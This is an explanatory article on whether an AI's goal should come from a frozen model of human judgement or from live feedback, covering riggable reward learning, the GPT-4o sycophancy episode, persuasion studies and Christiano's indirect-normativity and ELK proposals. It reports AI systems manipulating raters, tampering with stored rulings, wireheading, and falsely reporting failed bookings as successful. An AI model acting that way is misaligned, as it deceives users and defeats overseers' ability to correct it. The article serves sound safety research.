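# Freezing a human model to resist manipulation, and the errors this locks in

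## What does it mean to freeze a human model?

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to achieve, so some let human judgement define the goal. The system then searches for actions that a person, or a stand-in for a person, would approve of. Such a stand-in is called a human model. It can be anything that represents someone's judgement and that a computer can query, from a program that learns from people's ratings to a simulated brain. Freezing a human model means fixing it at one moment and never updating it, and the result is called a snapshot. The alternative is live input, in which living people give judgements while the AI is acting, and those judgements change what it aims at. An AI can mislead living people, but they can also notice that something has gone wrong and say so.

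*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with an envelope. Suppose someone tells a new AI to maximise the reward function, a rule that gives each course of events a number, that a person wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The AI may have to open the envelope to learn its goal, but nothing it does now can change what the person wrote then. The paper calls such a process uninfluenceable because its result depends only on facts outside the AI's control.

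If the instruction instead refers to the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own reward and put it inside, or influence whoever writes it. This process is riggable, meaning that the AI can push the expected result in a direction that suits it.

The hour-old letter is fixed input, and the letter still to come is live input. The live letter gives the writer another hour, in which she may remember something she left out, or see what the AI is doing and change her instructions. If the AI works from the hour-old letter, any mistake she made in writing it becomes part of the AI's goal.

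Armstrong and colleagues also give a version in which the AI must maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the AI on. The writer still has an hour to change her mind, and the AI gains nothing by forging a letter, because a forgery is no evidence of what she would have written in its absence. Such counterfactual input is a possible compromise, but the writer in the imagined hour never sees the AI at work, so she cannot object to anything it does.

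### Kinds of human model

An envelope holds one judgement, but most human models have to cover cases the person was never asked about. These models differ greatly in how much of the person they represent.

The least faithful kind is the reward model, and AI developers use it routinely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AIs to play Atari games and to control simulated robots without telling them the rules for scoring. The software showed a person two clips of the AI's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them, and the average choice took three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to assign numbers to moments of behaviour so that the preferred clips had the higher totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the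 predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the AI learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to behave in ways that the network scores highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the AI's interactions with its environment, so the network did nearly all of the scoring.

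Companies that build chatbots apply the same idea to text, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to people's preferences between pairs of answers, and finally adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. By 2026, RLHF was one stage of a longer training process that also rewards correct answers in fields where a program can check them. The preferences usually come from many raters, so the reward model doesn't represent any particular person. Lambert calls its score a proxy for the true objective at best, and warns that training too hard to raise it gives bad results.

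A reward model built this way can be either a snapshot or live. Christiano and colleagues kept theirs live by collecting comparisons while the AI trained. Had they stopped, the same network would have become a snapshot on that day. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on preferences that people gave beforehand offline RLHF, and training with new preferences arriving along the way online RLHF. So both options are in ordinary use, if only for training and on a small scale. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training kept the AI from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, which gave them a reason to prefer the live version.

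A language model can also imitate one named person. Researchers call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would, based on the person's real responses. The paper also describes every twin as lossy by design, because no set of responses captures a whole person.

The scores of some existing digital twins look impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews and surveys reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a large American questionnaire, 86% as consistently as the participants did when they retook it. Twins from another project, Twin-2K-500, drew on more than 500 responses per person and averaged 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which puts the benchmark near 82%. People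 don't fully reproduce their own answers, so a snapshot depends somewhat on the day it is taken.

Little of that accuracy may come from data about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered study, compared twins with their human counterparts and found them only minimally better than "empty personas", which lack the individual's data. The twins' answers varied too little from person to person, showed more knowledge and rationality than people's answers, and leaned both pro-human and pro-technology. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that a model can keep its average error low on personality questionnaires by staying close to what people in general would answer, though the older GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Synthetic Personalities* also cites evidence that post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF, makes language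 models behave less like people. All of these findings come from questionnaires and behavioural tasks, which are very different from judging an AI's plans. But if someone froze a twin of this quality and made it the source of an AI's goal, much of the goal would come from a typical respondent and the language model's own tendencies, and only a little from the person the twin is supposed to represent.

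An emulated brain would be the most faithful kind of human model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, which need only match a system's outputs. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The same difference would matter for judgement, since the hardest questions for a human model are those on which the person left no record.

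No human emulation exists in 2026, and none is close. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an adult fruit fly about 140,000, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest piece of human brain that researchers had mapped down to individual connections measured about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Fly maps are complete, and *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented one of a male fly's entire central nervous system. A wiring map is not enough for an emulation, because it gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out, among other things, their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out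 that it had not released the part that would be new. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed a wave of similar demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* forecasts a human brain on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

Emulations still matter here because a goal can refer to a computation that nobody has run. The digit of pi at position 10^100 has a definite value, though no one knows it. Similarly, some proposals define an AI's goal as whatever a certain emulated person would conclude, and leave the AI to estimate the answer. The defining computation is the process whose output fixes the goal, whether or not any machine ever runs it.

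### What stays fixed

"Freezing a person's judgement" can mean several things. An AI that assigns hospital beds might aim for whatever the hospital's ethicist considers fair.

The designers could freeze her verdicts, say the 300 rulings she has made so far. The letter in the envelope is one example. A snapshot like this is easy to inspect, but it contains no answer for case 301 unless that case matches an old one.

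They could instead freeze a model of how she judges, such as a reward model trained on the 300 rulings or a digital twin of her. This model can return an answer for any new case. It will keep applying the standards it learned, including any errors about how she judged at the time, even if her views change or new facts emerge.

Or they could freeze the starting point of a longer deliberation. The snapshot is then an emulation of the ethicist, and the designers let it read, consult others and think for a year before it rules. The emulation learns as it runs, so by the end of the year it no longer matches the snapshot, and it might abandon half of her 300 rulings. Only its starting state and the conditions under which it thinks stay fixed. Unlike a stored list or a reward model, the emulation has some chance of finding its own mistakes, if a person could find them from that starting point with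 that information. It is also the option whose results the designers can least predict.

### Manipulation, tampering, wireheading and persuasion

An AI whose score depends on the ethicist's approval can raise that score without assigning beds any better. It can also change her mind in ways nobody would object to. The hospital case gives an example of each.

| Term | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
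| Manipulation | Changes what people judge or say by misleading them or bypassing their reasoning | It leaves patients' complaints out of the weekly report, and the ethicist rates the week as fair |
| Tampering | Alters the stored model, its inputs or its output | It edits the file of past rulings so that "unfair" reads "fair" |
| Wireheading | Gets a high score by seizing the source of the score | It sets its own score to the maximum and stops assigning beds |
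| Legitimate persuasion | Changes a judgement by giving true reasons that the person can check | It shows her complete waiting times, she finds a group of patients she had overlooked, and she revises her ruling |

The categories overlap. Wireheading is an outcome in which the AI's score no longer measures anything, and tampering is the usual way to reach it. Manipulation doesn't require an intention to deceive, and Armstrong and colleagues note that an AI may exploit human biases by accident. If reports without complaints earn better ratings, trial and error will favour them, even if nothing in the system represents the ethicist as a person with beliefs.

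The line between manipulation and persuasion is the hardest to draw. In both cases her opinion changes and the score rises, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. An AI could also mislead her with a report in which every figure is true, by selecting which figures to include. The idea of a riggable process does not separate manipulation from persuasion either, because an AI that knows which honest argument will convince her, and chooses whether to present it, steers the outcome as surely as one that lies.

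A snapshot therefore gives uneven protection. It removes the living ethicist from the process, so an AI no longer gains by manipulating her, but the benefit of persuading her is lost too. A snapshot does not by itself prevent tampering or wireheading, because the frozen model is still a file on some computer, and an AI that can reach the file can change it.

### Two claims to test

The case for freezing and the case against it each come down to a short claim.

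If a human model never changes, an AI cannot manipulate it into answering the same question differently. This is clearly true of a list of verdicts. It is also true of a frozen way of judging, but the protection may be weaker than it appears, because the AI still chooses which plans to submit and can search for ones that the model wrongly rates highly. For a deliberation, it depends on who can speak to the person deliberating.

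*Nobody can correct a snapshot.* Wrongly entered ratings stay in the model, as do factual beliefs that were false at the time and moral views that the person would have dropped a year later. There may be exceptions. A deliberation might correct itself, and designers might agree in advance on a procedure for replacing an old snapshot with a newer one, although the AI could then try to influence the people the new one is taken from.

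The claims are in tension because a channel that lets people correct the goal also lets an AI influence it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". An uninfluenceable process requires designers to work out a great deal rigorously beforehand. For example, if the AI is supposed to learn its goal by asking a parent, designers must first define "asking" and "parent" in terms the machine can apply. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

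## How can an AI manipulate the people who give it feedback?

When an AI learns its goal from people's answers while it is acting, those answers also determine its score. The AI can then raise its score by changing the answers. If people are about to ask for something difficult, the AI may score higher by getting them to ask for something easy than by doing the difficult thing.

Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm earns the most reward if it tells the user the password first, in which case the exchange only looks like a security check.

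To manipulate the people who give it feedback, an AI needs both an incentive, meaning that changing their answers raises its score, and the ability to change those answers. Most studies test only one of the two.

### How the goal comes to depend on the AI's actions

Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that takes a fixed number of actions and observes something after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history, h. A reward function, R, gives every complete history a number. The AI doesn't know which reward function is the right one, so it has a learning process, ρ, which assigns probabilities:

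P(R | h, ρ)

This is the probability that R is the correct goal, given history h. For example, if the AI believes whatever a certain person tells it, the bridge-building reward function has a probability of 1 after any history in which she says "build the bridge".

The AI picks a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h).

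The inner sum averages one history's score over the possible goals, weighting each goal by its probability given that history. The outer sum then averages these results over histories, according to how likely each one is under the policy.

In the inner sum, the history determines both the score under each goal, R(h), and which goal counts, P(R | h, ρ). An AI can therefore increase V by doing well at a given goal or by bringing about a history after which an easier goal counts as correct, and both count equally in the formula.

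For a process to be uninfluenceable, there must be a rule, η, that gives the probability of each goal in each environment, μ (the facts about the world that the AI has to discover). The AI's beliefs about its goal must then follow from its beliefs about the environment:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The AI's actions can then reveal the goal, as opening the hour-old envelope does, but they cannot set it.

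Unriggability is a weaker condition. After any history h, averaging the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected goal, e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R. A process is unriggable if, at every point, the AI's forecast of e(h) is the same whichever policy it then follows, and riggable otherwise. In an unriggable process, the AI may still learn a great deal, but it cannot plan to move the average in a direction it has chosen. Honest evidence works the same way. A doctor who orders a test can't expect beforehand that the result will, on average, make her more confident of her diagnosis.

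Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if medicine is the right goal, because rewards come more easily in banking. The child asks one parent, whose answer determines which goal is right. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents would say.

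| What the child believes beforehand | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

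If the parents agree, there is a fact about the family that fixes the child's goal, and asking either of them reveals it.

If the parents' answers are independent, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the expected result either way. But no fact about the family fixes the goal. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will become certain of banking after asking the mother, or of medicine after asking the father. If a fact about the family fixed the goal, the child could become certain only of the correct career. Banking and medicine can't both be the correct goal for the same family, so the process is influenceable.

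In the last case, the child already knows how each parent will answer and so chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing from her answer.

Armstrong and colleagues then subtract one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, accepting a certain loss to end up with the easier goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the mother is the worse action under either goal, since asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 if banking is the goal, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is.

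An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the AI's goal is always for its opponent to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the goals and then lose. Unriggability concerns only the average goal, which doesn't reflect which side the AI is playing when it gets each goal.

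### The theorem about certain losses

The child's willingness to lose a point is typical of riggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if, from some point on, another policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the process might settle on. They prove that an AI acting optimally never does this if its process is unriggable. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal policy does. Relabelling replaces the reward functions with others in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

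The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, at some point two actions, say left and right, must lead to different expected goals. The proof replaces the goal that follows from going left with one that gives left 1 point and right 2. It replaces the goal that follows from going right with one that gives left −1 and right 0. Both goals now give right one point more than left. But an AI that goes left acquires the first goal and scores 1, while an AI that goes right acquires the second and scores 0, so the AI goes left.

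The theorem shows that all riggable processes share a structure that can lead an AI to sacrifice reward, but whether it does depends on the particular rewards. For example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother if asking carries no penalty.

Another theorem in the paper shows that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same optimal behaviour. But the counterpart can have strange goals that nobody intended. For the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents would say "banker", the counterpart's goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

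Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. They do not prove this, but there is a good reason to believe it. For the process to be unriggable, people's modifications would have to be the same on average whatever the AI did, told them or hid from them. People who never reacted to the AI would meet this condition, but their corrections would be useless.

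The mathematics assumes an AI that knows all the relevant probabilities and chooses the best policy, which no language model does. But trial and error can lead to similar behaviour without any such calculation, as it did for simple agents trained in a gridworld in the same paper. Experiments have tested whether this also happens with language models when the reward comes from users.

### Training a chatbot on its users' reactions

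Chatbot companies collect a lot of free feedback when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model is trained to get positive feedback from users. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the paper's tests. Other language models played the users, who talked with the model and rated the conversations. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model held more conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

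There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. In the second, users were undecided about a harmful action, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they tried it and had a good time. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. In the fourth, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see the error.

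Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged violence and drug use. The adviser left out the risks of the harmful action, and many more users went ahead with it. On political questions, the model agreed with even the most extreme views. The booking assistant learned to report failed bookings as successful, or to talk the user out of the trip before the failure came up, for instance by asking whether going to New York was a good idea in this weather.

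These results depend on users who reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues accept that most people talking to a therapist wouldn't do this. So they divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other was independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the groups. Treating the groups differently produces the highest total rating, so there is an incentive to manipulate even when few users are susceptible.

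Such a model is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with a second language model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

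Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapist model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this doesn't reveal the model's actual goal. But it fits the idea that training can produce manipulation without a stated plan to manipulate.

The experiment is strong evidence about the incentive to manipulate, because a safety-trained model learned to exploit its raters, as did larger Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence about the ability to manipulate, because no real person took part. Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and they call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. The simulated users were also fixed language models, so training searched for replies that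 they rated wrongly, and they did not change over the months as real users might. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real annotators, by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT was then using. Users found the updated chatbot strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

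The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's stored memories of users' past chats made the sycophancy worse, though how they contributed is less clear.

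OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well. The final check therefore relied on user approval, the same kind of evidence that training had been pushing upwards, so a model that had become better at pleasing users would do well on it.

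OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and because several changes went in together, nobody can say how much of the shift came from the ratings alone. Training made agreeable replies more likely because people tend to reward them, but the account doesn't show that GPT-4o planned to win approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery that people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a human judgement, and a sufficiently capable AI could try to influence that too.

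Other developers have also had trouble with thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training conversational models for a product with real users, reports that models built to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. They tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. The developers used its predictions only as an extra score for ranking possible replies.

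### Do real users reward replies that mislead them?

An AI has an incentive to manipulate real people only if replies that distort their judgement also earn better ratings from them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half to a version that did not.

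People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The experiment assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference between the versions must have caused these effects. An AI trained to maximise these ratings would learn to give the replies that shifted people's judgement. The experiment shows how people reward sycophancy, but because the researchers built the sycophantic version on purpose, it doesn't show how an AI becomes sycophantic.

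Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this but less conclusive. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, make value judgements on their behalf or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. However, among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

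Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (a reward model trained on human comparisons). Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for harm. The ratings show only a correlation, and people who ask a chatbot to decide things for them may simply approve of replies more readily. Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that some users really do want to defer to it.

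Training can teach a model subtler forms of deception than flattery. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top score to more than 80% of replies after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces flattery to the preference data and sets out conditions under which the data bias the reward towards it and the model's behaviour shifts accordingly.

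*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) emphasises that people's preferences form partly through interaction with AI systems. This complicates measuring manipulation as a departure from what people "really" prefer, because there may be no preference free of AI influence to compare with.

### How persuasive are current AI systems?

The models that Williams and colleagues trained were small, and simulated users are easy to win over. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that real people cannot reliably resist an AI's arguments either, which makes the incentive to manipulate them matter more. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting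 with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which it was. Other participants had a non-political chat for comparison.

The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

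| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the average for AI.

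In the remaining experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. One with a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost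 no relation to how much of what they heard was false.

A person who supervises an AI live often has to rely on the AI's explanation of what it did, and a long explanation full of specific claims may convince her whether or not it is true. Shortening and slowing the AI's messages would probably help, but an AI restricted in this way was still about as persuasive as a champion debater with hours of coaching.

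Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models could persuade people, not whether they had an incentive to, since the models were told to persuade and given strategies that had worked before. The online participants mostly discussed public policy and had no responsibility for an AI's behaviour. A supervisor with access to records, colleagues and time might resist better. But knowledge gave only modest protection in these experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. None of the studies described here shows an AI that, without being told to persuade, talks real people into changing the goal it is pursuing.

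The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring for public opinion but less so for feedback, because users usually rate a reply within minutes of reading it, when the effect is strongest. With live input, someone can ask the same people again after the effect has worn off, but a snapshot taken on the day of the conversation would preserve the opinion that the AI had just talked people into.

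## Which proposals define an AI's goal by a fixed human model?

If an AI can talk people into a judgement that raises its own score, one remedy is to define its goal by the judgement of people it can't talk to. These could be people as they were before the AI was switched on, or emulated people in an imagined setting. The AI must work out what they would conclude and act on it. The proposals differ in how they specify the person and how much thinking the person does before the answer counts. All the proposals are theoretical, and most assume an AI that will pursue any goal written as mathematics. Nobody yet knows how to train such an AI.

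### One emulated person with unlimited computing power

An early proposal came from Paul Christiano, who later led the experiments on learning from people's choices between video clips. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make precise an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Instead of telling an AI what is worth pursuing, its designers give it a procedure for finding out. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

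1. Researchers record data about one person's brain, such as brain scans.
2. They define a model of that brain, H, as whatever a brute-force search through possible models would find to explain the data.
3. They define an idealised computer, T, with unlimited memory and speed, and put H in an imagined setting where H can use it.
4. In that setting, H thinks and runs programs for as long as H likes, and finally outputs a verdict, U.
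5. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Only the scans and the written definitions physically exist. Nobody carries out the search or runs H. The designers freeze the starting point of a deliberation, as with the emulated ethicist.

The AI would have to estimate U rather than compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay on the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count these primes, but mathematicians know that about one number in 9 × 10^29 in that range is prime. An AI might similarly know a good deal about U. According to *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion in which Christiano answered critics, an AI that could reason as well as people would avoid anything people suspect would score badly under U, such as torture.

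H could give its verdict as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible outcome, which the AI would then maximise. In the discussion, Christiano preferred to have H output a single number. The AI's behaviour can affect this number, even though a fixed computation has a fixed result, because the AI is itself a program and H has enough computing power to simulate it. H can watch what the simulated AI does and choose a high number if it acts well. H could also give detailed instructions this way, for instance by choosing a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better-designed system.

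The drawback is that H is now looking at the AI, which may let the AI influence H. One participant thought the AI might get H to choose a verdict that was easy to maximise, and called this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the computation should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside the computation know enough to let some in safely.

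### What the emulated person would have to do

Critics also suggested that a real person locked in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating a pleasant place to live and a community to work with. Its members could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth.

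Under that answer, the first person has to build a functioning society alone, and keep their values from drifting while they do it, before any moral question comes up. One critic considered this far too hard for anybody. Christiano himself pointed out that a person who finds a computer of infinite power will soon realise that the situation is hypothetical. Their values may then drift because they change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

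The proposal must also allow for typing errors, because if H accidentally starts a program that never finishes, the computation never produces a verdict. The designers could stop any program that would take more than, say, a million years, but H eventually needs to run programs without a time limit. One participant suggested giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever finish. No real computer can do this for every program, but a mathematical definition can still refer to it.

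Another objection is that if a person's considered values turn out to be partly selfish, H may conclude that the AI should look after H, the emulation, rather than the living person whose brain the researchers scanned. This could happen because H would use "me" to mean the emulation.

The deepest disagreement in the discussion was over what the AI could know about U. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the scan file that nobody can practically reverse. In principle little changes, because an unlimited search would still find the scans and then H. People would still be confident that U counts torture as bad, because they know how the designers made the fingerprint. An AI with only the formula could not work this out. So it is unsafe to assume that the AI can draw every conclusion about U that people can.

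The original scans are easier to use than a hash, but the critic doubted that an AI with modest computing power could build a usable model of a person from them either. Christiano suggested that the AI could ask people, or use the models that people have of one another. The critic asked what questions the AI could put to them when nobody can define "torture" for it mathematically. They didn't settle the point.

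Christiano never recommended building this. In his essay's abstract he wrote, "I don't think it's an adequate solution to the AI control problem." He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He valued the precision mainly because it let critics say exactly what was wrong.

### A chain of real people

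About nine years later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, published a different version in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The report is mostly about getting an AI to say truthfully what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves, a problem known as ELK. One appendix discusses how designers could use a solution to ELK to choose an AI's actions.

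ARC proposes asking a person to judge only the next 24 hours, which people can do reasonably well, and building up a long-term judgement by delegation. Just asking the AI how good a plan's consequences are wouldn't work, because judging the distant future may take concepts that people don't yet have, for example to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally.

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts the user's life tomorrow in each case, and the user asks questions about both futures. If she misses a meal in only one future, she will probably prefer to delegate to the version of herself who ate. That version is H₁. The AI then predicts which future person H₁ would delegate to, and that person is H₂. The process repeats for a very long time. Finally, the AI picks the action it predicts the last delegate, H_limit, would like best.

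Each person judges only a small step, but after many steps the delegates may have learned enough to judge things that today's user could not. They can also delegate to a machine or to someone they consider wiser. Today's user chooses H₁, and this is the only judgement taken directly from a person. Every later judgement is predicted, so the user's present judgement is fixed as a starting point, much as in the 2012 proposal.

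Christiano had two main reasons for the change. He had come to doubt that an AI capable of gaining power in the world could also reason about the older, very abstract definition. The new definition mostly requires ordinary predictions about people, plus predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. He also worried that people in the strange setting with the infinite computer might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The delegates instead live in the real world with an AI protecting them, and ideally none of them could tell that they were there to define a goal.

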